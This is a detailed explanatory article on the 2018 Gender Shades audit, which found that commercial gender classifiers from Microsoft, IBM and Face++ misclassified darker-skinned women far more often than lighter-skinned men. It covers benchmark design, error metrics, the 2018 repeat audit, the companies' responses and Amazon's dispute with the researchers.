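# Gender Shades: the 2018 audit of commercial gender-classification systems

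## Face-analysis accuracy claims before 2018

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face "male" or "female". They found that the programs mislabelled between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research ran this audit in the spring of 2017, when published accuracy figures for face software were very high. In 2014, a Facebook-led team had scored within 0.2 percentage points of a human score on the field's best-known test, and by January 2015 two other groups had reported exceeding that human score. None of these figures measured gender classification, and all came from a collection of photographs in which most of the people were men and most were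 White.

### Detection, gender classification and recognition

Facial analysis covers several tasks. Face detection determines whether a picture contains a face, and where. Gender classification assigns one of two labels to a face. Face recognition determines whose face it is, either by comparing two pictures (verification) or by searching a collection for a match (identification).

A product may run these steps one after another, and each can fail on its own. Buolamwini encountered two of these failures. According to *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, an MIT Media Lab article on the audit, she submitted photographs of herself to commercial programs. In several cases the software found no face, and when it did find one, it consistently got her gender wrong.

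A good score on gender classification is weak evidence of accuracy at identity verification, and vice versa, because the two tasks require nearly opposite things. A gender classifier has to respond to what the women in its training photographs have in common and disregard the differences between them, which are exactly what a verification system needs. An early verification system shows how weakly the two scores can be related. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, built it from 65 small classifiers for visible traits such as hair colour, age and gender. Their "male" classifier was right on 81.22% of its test images, which is unimpressive for a choice between two answers. Yet the 65 classifiers together judged identity correctly 83.62% of the time on a hard benchmark, better than any earlier published method, presumably because a mistake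 about one trait does little damage when 64 others are available.

### What "human-level" meant

That benchmark was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people. Huang, Mattar and colleagues (2008) assembled it because most existing collections came from controlled settings and they wanted the ordinary variety of pose, lighting and expression. In the version of the test that became standard, software classifies each of 6,000 pairs of photographs as showing the same person or two different people. Nobody in a test pair appears in the corresponding training pairs. Huang and colleagues called this task "pair matching"; later papers mostly call it verification.

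*DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) described Facebook's verification system. The software located points around the eyes, nose and mouth, then used a three-dimensional model to turn the face towards the viewer. A nine-layer neural network converted the straightened face into a list of numbers, and the system compared two such lists to decide whether the faces belonged to the same person. The network was trained on 4.4 million Facebook photographs of 4,030 people. A single network reached 97.00% on LFW, and a combination of several reached 97.35%, against a human score of 97.53%. On 6,000 pairs, that is roughly 159 mistakes for the software and 148 for people, a difference smaller than the standard error reported for the software's result. The paper described the system as closely approaching human performance.

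The human score came from Kumar and colleagues, who put the LFW pairs in front of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Ten workers rated each pair for how confident they were that it showed one person, and the researchers averaged the ten ratings. They ran the test three ways:

| What the workers saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 99.20% |
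| The face only, with the rest blacked out | 97.53% |
| The surroundings only, with the face blacked out | 94.27% |

Taigman and colleagues used the middle figure. This was a reasonable choice, since face software ought to work from the face, but it measures people without information they would normally have. The bottom row is odd because people could do most of the test without seeing a face, using other clues in the news photographs, such as a press conference, a sports ground or the same backdrop twice. In their comparison, "human-level" meant matching the pooled answers of ten online workers on cropped pictures of mostly famous people. Kumar and colleagues gave no separate human scores for pictures of women or of any ethnic group.

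The human score of 97.53% on cropped photographs became the benchmark to beat. Lu and Tang (2014), in *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace*, reported 98.52% and announced that software had passed human performance on LFW for the first time. Their result was still below the human score on whole photographs. Zhou, Cao and Yin (2015), in *Naive-Deep Face Recognition*, then passed both human scores with 99.50%, getting only 30 pairs wrong.

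Zhou, Cao and Yin worked at Megvii, the company behind Face++, and of the three papers, theirs expresses the most doubt about its own result. They wrote that the "beyond human" system "does not really work as it seems". They tested the same system on a second benchmark, which they built from pictures of Chinese people to imitate an identity check. Verification software scores how similar two pictures are and counts them as a match if the score reaches a chosen threshold. A security check needs a very high threshold, so they set it to accept only one in 100,000 pairs of different people. LFW, with 6,000 pairs, is far too small to measure a rate that low. On the new benchmark, the system accepted only 66% of the genuine matches at this threshold. The researchers then showed the failed cases to people, who could solve 90% of them.

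The fall from 99.50% to 66% reflects both a much stricter criterion and a new set of faces. Zhou and colleagues tested people only on pairs that the software had already failed, so 90% is not a human score for the whole benchmark. They attributed much of the difficulty to age. Their training pictures came from the web and showed mainly celebrities, whom they described as "smiling, make-up, young, and beautiful", whereas an identity check may compare pictures taken years apart. They named "data bias" as a main obstacle for the field, meaning this kind of imbalance, and did not compare results by gender or skin colour. Still, two years before the audit, one of the three companies it covered had published evidence that a near-perfect benchmark score could fail to carry over to other faces and conditions.

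### What an average on LFW leaves open

Buolamwini and Gebru cited an estimate by Han and Jain that LFW was about 77.5% male and 83.5% White. They pointed out that the DeepFace paper did not break down its 97.35% accuracy on LFW by race or gender, which left it unclear whether the figure applied to people whom LFW hardly represents.

Aggregate accuracy is an average in which each group counts in proportion to its size. If the overall error rate is E and a group makes up a share w of the test, the error rate within that group can be anything from zero to E/w. DeepFace's overall error rate was 2.65%. If all its mistakes had fallen on the 16.5% of faces that were not White, the error rate for those faces would have been 16%. For women, who made up 22.5% of the faces, the maximum is about 12%. If women who were not White made up 3.7% of the faces (22.5% of 16.5%), software could have been wrong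 about 71% of them and still have scored 97.35%. The published average does not rule out any of these rates, but they are upper limits rather than estimates of how DeepFace behaved, and the calculation treats LFW as a test of single faces when it scores pairs.

The people who built and used LFW knew that it was skewed. Huang and colleagues wrote that its biases included few badly lit pictures and few side views. Side views were scarce because they had collected the faces with an automatic detector. Faces that the detector missed never entered the benchmark, so any group it missed more often would be scarcer there too. Taigman and colleagues noted that about 75% of LFW was male and that professional photographers had taken most of the pictures. They raised this as a technical matter, to explain why a system tuned to one collection tends to do worse on another.

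### Earlier measurements by group

Researchers had in fact been measuring group differences for years, though mostly outside the race for LFW scores. As early as 2002, tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that commercial recognition software did worse on women than on men, and generally worse on younger people than on older ones. The fullest study before DeepFace was by Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012), in *Face Recognition Performance*. They used 102,942 police mugshots from Pinellas County, Florida, two of each person, and ran six recognition algorithms on them, three of them commercial. For each group they held false matches at 0.1% and counted how many of the true matches the software accepted. The commercial systems, which the study left anonymous, gave these percentages:

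| Group | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 89.5 | 81.6 | 70.3 |
| Men | 94.4 | 89.3 | 80.9 |
| Black | 88.7 | 81.3 | 74.0 |
| White | 94.4 | 89.0 | 79.8 |
| Hispanic | 95.7 | 90.7 | 87.3 |
| Aged 18 to 30 | 91.7 | 86.1 | 76.5 |
| Aged 30 to 50 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 80.7 |
| Aged 50 to 70 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 83.6 |

All three algorithms did worst on women, Black people and the young. To test whether training data was the cause, Klare and colleagues retrained an algorithm of their own on one group at a time. It scored 80.2% on Black faces when trained only on Black faces, up from 75.4% when trained only on White faces. Training only on women did not improve its score on women, which was 71.5%, compared with 73.0% after training on an equal mix of women and men. The researchers suspected that women were harder to match for some other reason, possibly make-up, which can change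 how a face looks from one photograph to the next.

The mugshot results come from a large sample and hold across systems from different makers. In 2019, NIST also found differences between demographic groups in most of the recognition algorithms it studied, according to infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software* (2019). But Klare and colleagues divided people by gender, race, and age separately, and published no figure for Black women.

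The main evidence on gender classification itself was a NIST study by Ngan and Grother (2015), *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms*. Its title mentions face recognition because NIST used one name for all its face tests until July 2023. Ngan and Grother tested nine algorithms from five companies and one university on 951,766 visa photographs and mugshots, nearly half of them of women. The best algorithm, from the Japanese company NEC, was right 96.5% of the time. All nine were less accurate on women than on men, by 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points.

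The algorithms at the two ends of that range had nearly the same overall accuracy, which hid how much their gender gaps differed. Tsinghua University's was right on 88.6% of all faces, and one from the company Zhuhai-Yisheng on 88.1%. Tsinghua's had the smallest gap (87.7% for women and 89.5% for men), and Zhuhai-Yisheng's had the largest (81.9% for women and 94.4% for men).

Ngan and Grother also tested the nine programs on gender classification using Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). They counted 10,256 pictures of men among its 13,233, so a program that always answered "male" would score 77.5%. One of the nine scored lower than that, at 76.2%.

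Age made a large difference too. Accuracy on women fell steadily after 50 for all nine algorithms. For one of them, from the company Cognitec, it fell from 97.3% among women in their twenties to 49.2% among those aged 81 to 90. The study covered ethnicity in much less depth. Ngan and Grother used visa applicants' countries as a stand-in for ethnicity and compared 14 places (Buolamwini and Gebru give the number as ten), including Argentina, Brazil, Russia and Taiwan. Most of the algorithms did worst on people from Taiwan and Japan, where they tended to mislabel men as women. None of the 14 places was in Africa or the Caribbean, so the largest public test of gender classification did not show how well such software worked on the people for whom the audit would later find the highest error rates.

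None of the three audited companies, Microsoft, IBM and Face++, had entered an algorithm in the NIST study. Buolamwini and Gebru found no scores on any gender benchmark in the companies' documentation, although Adience, a public benchmark, had been available since 2014. The companies did not describe their training data either. Microsoft warned in its documentation that its face service "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its terms of use.

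The claims of human parity were about face verification, which the audit did not test. MIT Media Lab compared the audit's error rates with a major US technology company's claim of more than 97% accuracy, and quoted Buolamwini as saying that benchmarks "can give us a false sense of progress". The comparison makes a fair point about test sets, but it does not show that DeepFace or any other verification system was less accurate than its makers had reported. The three audited products had no published gender-classification accuracy scores for the audit to contradict.

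## How the audit was done and what it found

To test the three products, Buolamwini and Gebru needed photographs of enough people in each group they meant to compare, so they first checked whether two existing benchmarks were suitable. IJB-A, which NIST released in 2015, contains pictures of 500 public figures. Its makers aimed for geographic variety and chose the pictures without using a face detector, which avoided one known weakness of LFW. Adience contains pictures of 2,284 people from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

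Buolamwini and Gebru sorted both collections by skin type. One of them looked at a single picture of each person and rated their skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The scale runs from type I, very pale skin that burns easily, to type VI, very dark skin that never burns. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of the 2,194 people in Adience whose pictures were clear enough to label. IJB-A included just 22 darker-skinned women, so one extra mistake would raise the error rate for that group by 4.5 percentage points.

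Gender Shades grouped faces by skin type rather than race because people in one racial category can look very different from each other, and because racial categories vary between countries. Another reason was that default camera settings tend to suit lighter skin, so a photograph of a darker face may contain less detail for software to use.

### The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark

Neither collection was balanced enough, so Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB) from official portraits of 1,270 members of six national parliaments. They chose politicians because their identities are public and their photographs are available on government websites under permissive licences. To get similar numbers of women and men, they used the Inter-Parliamentary Union's ranking of countries by women's share of seats. Rwanda came first, with 61.3%, and Senegal and South Africa were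 the next African countries on the list. Iceland, Sweden and Finland were all in the top ten and have mostly lighter-skinned populations.

The result was far more even than either earlier benchmark:

| Share of people (%) | IJB-A | Adience | PPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4 | 7.4 | 21.3 |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0 | 6.4 | 25.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2 | 44.6 | 23.3 |
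| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4 | 41.6 | 30.3 |

The set was balanced by skin type overall but not within countries. Everyone from Senegal and Rwanda had darker skin, everyone from Iceland had lighter skin, and only 3.1% of the European members had darker skin. South Africa, with 437 portraits, was the only country with a substantial number of both. Elsewhere, a difference in results between skin types could also reflect differences between parliaments and how their members were photographed.

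Three annotators, including the two researchers, labelled every portrait for gender and skin type, and a dermatologist, Helen Raynham, made the final decision on skin type. The annotators judged gender from the politician's name, a title such as Mr or Ms, and the photograph. They used only "female" and "male" because the products returned no other labels. Buolamwini and Gebru called this view of gender "reductionist" and noted that the companies did not explain whether their software was meant to detect sex or gender identity. The gender labels record how other people perceived each politician, based partly on names and titles that the software was not given.

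### Error rates by group

In April and May 2017, the researchers sent the portraits to each company's API, the interface developers use to submit images and get labels back. They picked Microsoft and IBM for their large market share and public demonstrations. Google had no public gender classifier at the time. The researchers added Face++ to see whether gender classification followed a pattern found in earlier work, in which recognition systems from Western and Asian countries each did better on faces from their own region. They could test only half of that pattern with PPB, because it included no Asian parliament.

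Buolamwini, whose master's thesis of August 2017 is an earlier version of the audit, ran the products with their default settings, as a developer in a hurry might. The published paper gives these error rates, in per cent (the group sizes are worked out from its percentages):

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (1,270) | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Darker-skinned women (about 271) | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
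| Darker-skinned men (about 318) | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women (about 296) | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men (about 385) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, who made up about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for 61% to 72% of the mistakes. Microsoft and IBM did best on lighter-skinned men. Face++ did best on darker-skinned men, but the difference was trivial, since it misclassified about two darker-skinned men and three lighter-skinned men.

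The Face++ results are the clearest argument for intersectional evaluation, which means scoring combined groups. Face++ misclassified almost no darker-skinned men and 6.0% of lighter-skinned women. Adding separate effects for skin type and gender would predict an error rate of roughly 6% for darker-skinned women, but Face++ misclassified more than a third of them. The same calculation predicts about 8% for Microsoft and 19% for IBM, both well below the actual rates.

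Error rates also varied by skin type within the broad groups. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI facial recognition works better for white skin* (2018), a reprint of an MIT news article, two of the products had even higher error rates for women with type VI skin. One of them misclassified 46.5% of these women, while random guessing would misclassify about half.

Only IBM's product returned a confidence score, from 0 to 1, with each label. Buolamwini and Gebru found that the scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned women and men and mostly between about 0.75 and 1 for darker-skinned women. Even these lower scores overstated the software's accuracy. If a score of 0.75 meant a 75% chance of being right, at most about a quarter of the labels with higher scores should have been wrong, but IBM mislabelled more than a third of darker-skinned women. A developer who discarded low-confidence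 answers would have discarded more answers about darker-skinned women than about any other group.

None of the three APIs let developers move the cut-off between "female" and "male". Buolamwini and Gebru objected to this because moving the cut-off reduces errors for one gender but increases them for the other, and the companies had chosen the balance for everyone. On darker faces, nearly all of Face++'s errors were women labelled "male", so a cut-off that favoured "female" might have classified many of these women correctly while mislabelling some more men.

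### The headline score and the mix of faces

IBM's error rates for the four groups work out to about 94 mistakes on darker-skinned women, 38 on darker-skinned men, 21 on lighter-skinned women and one on a lighter-skinned man. Together, that is about 154 mistakes on 1,270 faces, an overall error rate of 12.1%.

Suppose now that IBM's software had kept exactly the same error rate for each group, but that the faces had come in IJB-A's proportions. Darker-skinned women would then have counted for 4.4% of the score and lighter-skinned men for 59.4%. The sum is

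0.044 × 34.7 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3 ≈ 5.1%.

This is a calculation from the published rates, not one of the audit's results. It isolates the effect of the mix and does not predict how IBM would have scored on IJB-A, whose pictures vary more in pose and lighting. Changing the mix cuts IBM's overall error rate by more than half without any improvement in the software, raising its accuracy from 88% on PPB to about 95%. The same change lowers the error rate from 6.3% to 2.2% for Microsoft and from 10.0% to 3.3% for Face++.

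A benchmark's demographic mix can also affect which product ranks first. Microsoft had the lowest error rate on PPB as a whole, but Face++ mislabelled 0.7% of the men, against Microsoft's 2.6%. At these rates, Face++ would have ranked first on a benchmark that was more than about 85% male; LFW was about 77.5% male.

### What the error rate measures

Buolamwini and Gebru define their error rate as one minus the positive predictive value (PPV). PPV for women normally means the share of faces labelled "female" that are women's. The share of women whom the software labels correctly is called the true positive rate (TPR). The published numbers make sense only if the two names have been swapped, so that the "error rate" is the share of each group that the software got wrong.

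Microsoft's figures can be used to check the paper's row headings. PPB contains 566 women and 704 men, and Microsoft's error rates are 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men. If these are shares of each group, Microsoft mislabelled about 61 women and 18 men. It therefore applied "female" to 505 women and 18 men, and 96.6% of those labels were right. It applied "male" to 686 men and 61 women, and 91.8% of those labels were right. The paper reports nearly the same figures, 96.5% and 91.7%, in the row headed TPR. Taking the headings literally gives a poorer fit, because the PPV for women would be about 90% and the paper reports 89.3%.

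Other evidence supports the same conclusion. "Gender Shades" interprets the high "TPR" for women as meaning that a "female" label is more likely to be correct than a "male" one, which describes PPV. It follows the method of Ngan and Grother, who defined accuracy for women as the share of all women who were classified correctly. Buolamwini's thesis directly states what share of the women each product labelled "male".

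The slip does not affect the error rates, but a reader who trusted the headings would conclude that Microsoft had mislabelled 16.3% of darker-skinned men and only 7.9% of darker-skinned women, the reverse of what happened.

Some error rates in the thesis cover only "detected" faces, leaving out those the software failed to find. The 19.23% rate for Microsoft on Rwandan men matches five mistakes out of 26, but the benchmark had 30 Rwandan men, so it seems four were not counted. NIST likewise excluded failed attempts from its accuracy figures. This is reasonable for a test of gender classification, but it means that the failure Buolamwini first encountered, when software could not find her face at all, does not count as an error.

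### Sampling error and the labels

The published error rates come without margins of error. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), which uses *Gender Shades* as a motivating example, describes confidence intervals as the direct remedy for this kind of uncertainty. For the 271 darker-skinned women, the usual 95% interval is roughly 29% to 40% for IBM's 34.7% error rate and 16% to 26% for Microsoft's 20.8%. So chance in which faces were chosen cannot plausibly explain the gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, and Microsoft's lower error rate than IBM and Face++ on darker-skinned women is probably real too. The difference between IBM and Face++ on these women is about one face, which is too small to be meaningful.

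An interval of this kind accounts only for random sampling error. It treats the 271 women as a random sample of a larger population, but they were politicians, nearly all from three African countries. PPB includes no parliament from South Asia, the Caribbean or the Americas, where many darker-skinned women also live.

The skin-type labels are also uncertain. A full Fitzpatrick assessment uses a questionnaire about how the skin reacts to the sun, but the audit had only photographs. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) cites dermatologists who considered such ratings subjective even when made by a specialist, with some errors of one or two types. It found little or no research on the ratings' consistency. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, 2021) compared the lightness of faces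 in photographs with direct instrument readings of skin colour. It concluded that noisy estimates from images can lead researchers to attribute a difference to race when it is actually related to skin lightness, and that measurements should come from controlled sources.

Buolamwini and Gebru expected labelling errors of one step, so they merged the six skin types into two groups and chose countries at opposite ends of the scale. This worked well for PPB. In the thesis, where a single research assistant without dermatological training did the labelling, only 217 of the 1,270 politicians were type III or IV, the two types next to the dividing line, so a one-step error would not have changed the group for most of the politicians. In IJB-A, 283 of the 500 people were type III or IV, so the figure of 79.6% lighter skin is much less reliable than the audit's own error rates.

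The thesis is also a rough test of how much the labels affect the results. Its error rates for darker-skinned women were 34.4% for IBM, 33.6% for Face++ and 19.6% for Microsoft, all within about a point of the published rates. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned men changed the most, from 1.7% in the thesis to 6.0% in the paper, so that figure is less reliable.

Outside researchers can no longer easily check the labels. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer distributes the portraits because European data-protection law now covers many of them, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. It announced the release of the products' original outputs instead.

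### Portraits, image quality and skin colour

Official portraits are relatively easy to classify because the politicians mostly face the camera in steady light, with a neutral expression or a smile. Buolamwini and Gebru called this an optimistic sample and expected higher error rates on everyday photographs. That is likely, but they did not test it, and politicians also differ from the general public in ways that could make them harder to classify. They are all adults, and many are middle-aged or older. The algorithms that Ngan and Grother tested had done worse on older women, and Buolamwini and Gebru did not break their results down by age. If the darker-skinned women in PPB were older on average than the lighter-skinned women, age would explain part of the gap in error rates.

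A more obvious objection concerns the photographs. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution than the African ones, and those from Rwanda and Senegal varied most in pose and lighting. The software might have been reacting to worse pictures. Buolamwini and Gebru answered by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and the most consistent in the whole benchmark:

| South African portraits, error rate (%) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
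|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women (about 154) | 23.8 | 36.0 | 33.1 |
| Darker-skinned men (about 192) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Lighter-skinned women (about 27) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lighter-skinned men (about 64) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

Better pictures did not help darker-skinned women, which is convincing evidence that image quality does not explain their high error rates. Microsoft and Face++ did slightly worse on the darker-skinned South African women than on darker-skinned women overall. The perfect scores for lighter-skinned women rest on only 27 faces, so the true error rate could be as high as about 10%, but that is still far below Microsoft's 23.8% for darker-skinned South African women.

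For darker-skinned men, by contrast, error rates were much higher outside South Africa. Microsoft made no mistakes on the 192 South Africans, so all of its roughly 19 errors were among the other 126 men, nearly all of whom were from Senegal and Rwanda. IBM's error rate was about 6% in South Africa and, by the same subtraction, about 21% elsewhere. Image quality, or something else particular to the Senegalese and Rwandan parliaments, may therefore explain much of the gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that differences between the countries' pictures did "not fully account" for the overall results. This is true for both men and women, but the evidence is much stronger for women.

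Gender Shades left open whether skin colour itself caused the differences in error rates. It suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender, such as hairstyles, that were rare in the companies' training data. The audit could not separate these possibilities because the people in its photographs differed in many ways at once. Later experiments tried to vary skin tone and hair separately.

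In her thesis, Buolamwini also tested a free research classifier associated with Adience, the benchmark in which lighter-skinned women were the largest group, slightly outnumbering lighter-skinned men. The classifier mislabelled 31.3% of the lighter-skinned women in PPB and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men. She took this as a sign that the number of faces from each group in the training data might not be the only thing that affects accuracy.

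## How the companies responded and what the repeat audit showed

On 19 December 2017, before making their results public, Buolamwini and Gebru sent Microsoft, IBM and Face++ a version of the paper that did not name any company. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at an academic conference on 24 February.

Computer-security researchers use a similar procedure for software flaws. They tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish the flaw along with anything the maker has done about it. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of Toronto, studied how well this had worked for face software and what effect publicly naming the companies had. They argued for naming several competitors at once because each would expect customers to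 compare it with the others. In 2012, Klare and colleagues had not named the commercial systems they tested, so no vendor had to answer for the results.

### New versions from all three companies

IBM released a new version of its product after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. If the count starts on 19 December 2017, IBM's release came on 23 February 2018, the day before the conference talk, and the other two came on 26 and 27 June.

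Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson, told MIT Media Lab that the new model used half a million images "with balanced types" and a different neural network. He said IBM had been working on the model for eight to nine months. He added that it was not specifically a response to the paper, but that IBM had tried to address Buolamwini's questions directly, "including her benchmark".

Microsoft linked its update to the audit more openly, in a June 2018 post that referred readers to the Gender Shades project. The company said its engineers had expanded and revised their training and testing data, begun collecting new data with a focus on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. It reported that error rates had fallen by up to 20 times for people with darker skin and by nine times for women. It added that training data should also cover differences in hairstyle, jewellery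 and eyewear.

Corbett and Vanian (2018) reported in *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology* that Megvii, the maker of Face++, had not said publicly whether it would respond. Their article appeared on 27 June, the same day the new Face++ version came out, going by the day count. Buolamwini and Raji also found no statement from the company, but they searched only English-language blog posts and American media, so they could have missed one in Chinese.

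### The repeat audit of August 2018

On 21 August 2018, Buolamwini and Raji ran PPB through the three products again. They added Amazon because it was promoting its face software, Rekognition, to police forces, and Kairos, a small American company, because it had publicly discussed the first audit.

| Error rate (%) | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
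|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7 | 16.97 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37 | not tested | 0.0 | not tested | 8.66 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.50 | not tested | 0.0 | not tested | 6.60 |

All five products still did worst on darker-skinned women and best on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Raji wrote that error for darker-skinned women fell by "17.7% - 30.4%", but these are percentage points. IBM halved its error rate, from 34.7% to 16.97%, which is a drop of 17.7 points. Face++ had the largest drop in points, 30.4, but Microsoft had the largest proportional drop, cutting its error rate almost 14-fold. The results also support Microsoft's claim of a ninefold improvement for women, since its error rate for all women fell from 10.7% to at most 1%.

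The rates leave out faces that the software failed to find. This probably made little difference for most of the products. IBM's 16.97% matches 46 mistakes among all 271 darker-skinned women, Amazon's 31.37% matches 85, and Kairos's 22.50% matches 61. Microsoft's 1.52% doesn't fit a total of 271 but fits four mistakes among 263 or 264, which suggests that its software found no face in seven or eight of the portraits. Counting those as failures would raise Microsoft's rate to a little over 4%, which would still be a large improvement but about the same as Face++'s rate.

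The new results also weaken the objection that poor photographs caused the original errors. Both audits used the same portraits, and better software could classify most of them correctly despite any faults in the images. Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* reported Buolamwini's argument that the improvements disproved any claim that physics was the core of the problem.

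### Why IBM reported 3.46%

IBM had published an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, the group on which its new model did worst, but Buolamwini and Raji's repeat audit found 16.97%. Most of the difference probably comes from which answers each side counted. IBM counted only answers to which its software gave a confidence score above 99%, while Buolamwini and Raji counted every answer, taking whichever label had the higher score.

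A confidence threshold excludes low-confidence answers from the error rate, and these are wrong more often than confident ones. On PPB, an error rate of 3.46% would mean at most nine mistakes on 271 darker-skinned women, so the threshold would have had to remove at least 37 of the 46 mistakes that the auditors counted. It would also have removed an unknown number of correct answers. A low error rate above a threshold is useful to a developer whose program can skip uncertain cases, but the developer also needs to know how often it would skip a face, and for which groups. The groups matter because IBM's software gave lower confidence scores for darker-skinned women in the first audit.

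IBM may also have tested different faces, because the auditors had not given PPB to any company and IBM worked from its own reconstruction. In June 2018, IBM described its update as a nearly tenfold decrease in error. That is the ratio of the original 34.7% error rate, which covered every answer, to the new 3.46%, which left some answers out. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by half when counted by the auditors' method.

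### Whether the audit caused the improvement

The three competing companies released new versions of their systems within about six months of receiving the paper, which suggests that the audit prompted them. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced theirs. Megvii, the company behind Face++, released its version one day after Microsoft, too soon to be reacting to Microsoft's announcement, so it must already have been working on it.

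Buolamwini and Raji also pointed out that all three products improved most for darker-skinned women, the group they had served worst. This is true in percentage points, but partly because an error rate that starts at 0.3% cannot fall by 17 points. In proportional terms, IBM improved less for darker-skinned women than for everyone else. Its mistakes on the whole benchmark fell from about 154 to about 56, while its mistakes on darker-skinned women fell from 94 to 46, so their share of the total rose from 61% in 2017 to 82% in 2018. At Microsoft and Face++, errors on darker-skinned women fell by about nine-tenths, roughly in line with errors overall. A general improvement in the software could have produced much the same pattern as a repair aimed at this group.

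The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited evidence that naming companies led them to improve, because nobody had tested either one in 2017. In August 2018 both had error rates close to those the named companies had started with, as one would expect if naming had made the difference. But they might have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point, and Buolamwini and Raji acknowledged that they could draw no conclusion about the two companies' rate of progress. The audit had also affected Kairos, which had responded to it publicly. Kairos released a new algorithm in October 2018, two months after the test, and its chief executive, Melissa Doval, said the research had inspired it, Biometric Update reported.

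The most direct evidence against a causal effect is IBM's own account that it began work on its new model eight to nine months before February 2018. That was May or June 2017, around the time of the audit's first tests and half a year before IBM received the paper. The audit may have changed how IBM tested and presented its model, but it probably did not start the project. The case for an effect is stronger at Microsoft, although publicity may not have been the only cause, since Gebru, who had done the audit work as a Stanford student, was by then at Microsoft Research.

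The companies may also have tuned their products to the test. Gender Shades gave enough detail for anyone to rebuild PPB from public websites, and Puri's remarks show that IBM paid attention to the benchmark. IBM probably did not tune heavily, because its error rate was still 17%. Microsoft's and Face++'s high scores on the same 1,270 portraits do not show whether their software had improved on other faces.

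Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) ran a later test in October 2019. Amazon, which was not named in the first audit but was named in the repeat audit that January, now reached 99.75% accuracy on gender classification. Clarifai, which neither audit had covered, still had a gap of 19.1 percentage points between groups. We would expect this pattern if public naming led companies to improve. However, the audited companies had not made the same progress on estimating age. They seem to have fixed the task that the audits had publicly criticised and left a related one largely unchanged.

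### The dispute with Amazon

Amazon rejected the repeat audit as soon as it appeared. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), called it "misleading" in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

Wood's main complaint was that the audit had tested gender classification, while police use face recognition to look for a match to a suspect. Wood said the two rested on completely different technology and training data. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, took Amazon's side and accused the press of confusing them. Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs testing for harmful bias, and that police can use gender labels to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition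 recommendations not followed*.

In April 2019 at least 25 AI researchers, including employees of Google, Facebook and Microsoft, signed an open letter calling on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, according to Metz and Singer's *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology*. The letter disputed Wood's technical claim. As quoted in VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*, it argued that researchers regard facial recognition and facial analysis as closely related and can use recognition data to train analysis models, so bias in one is "cause for concern in the other". The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a recent winner of the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon. Gebru also signed, so the group was not entirely independent of the audits.

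Amazon was right that a 31.37% error rate in gender classification does not precisely measure how often a police search would return a false match. The auditors had invited the objection by describing their aim as exposing weaknesses in "facial recognition products". But the error rate was still a reason for concern and testing, which is all the letter claimed. The errors also mattered in themselves because Amazon sold gender labels as a feature.

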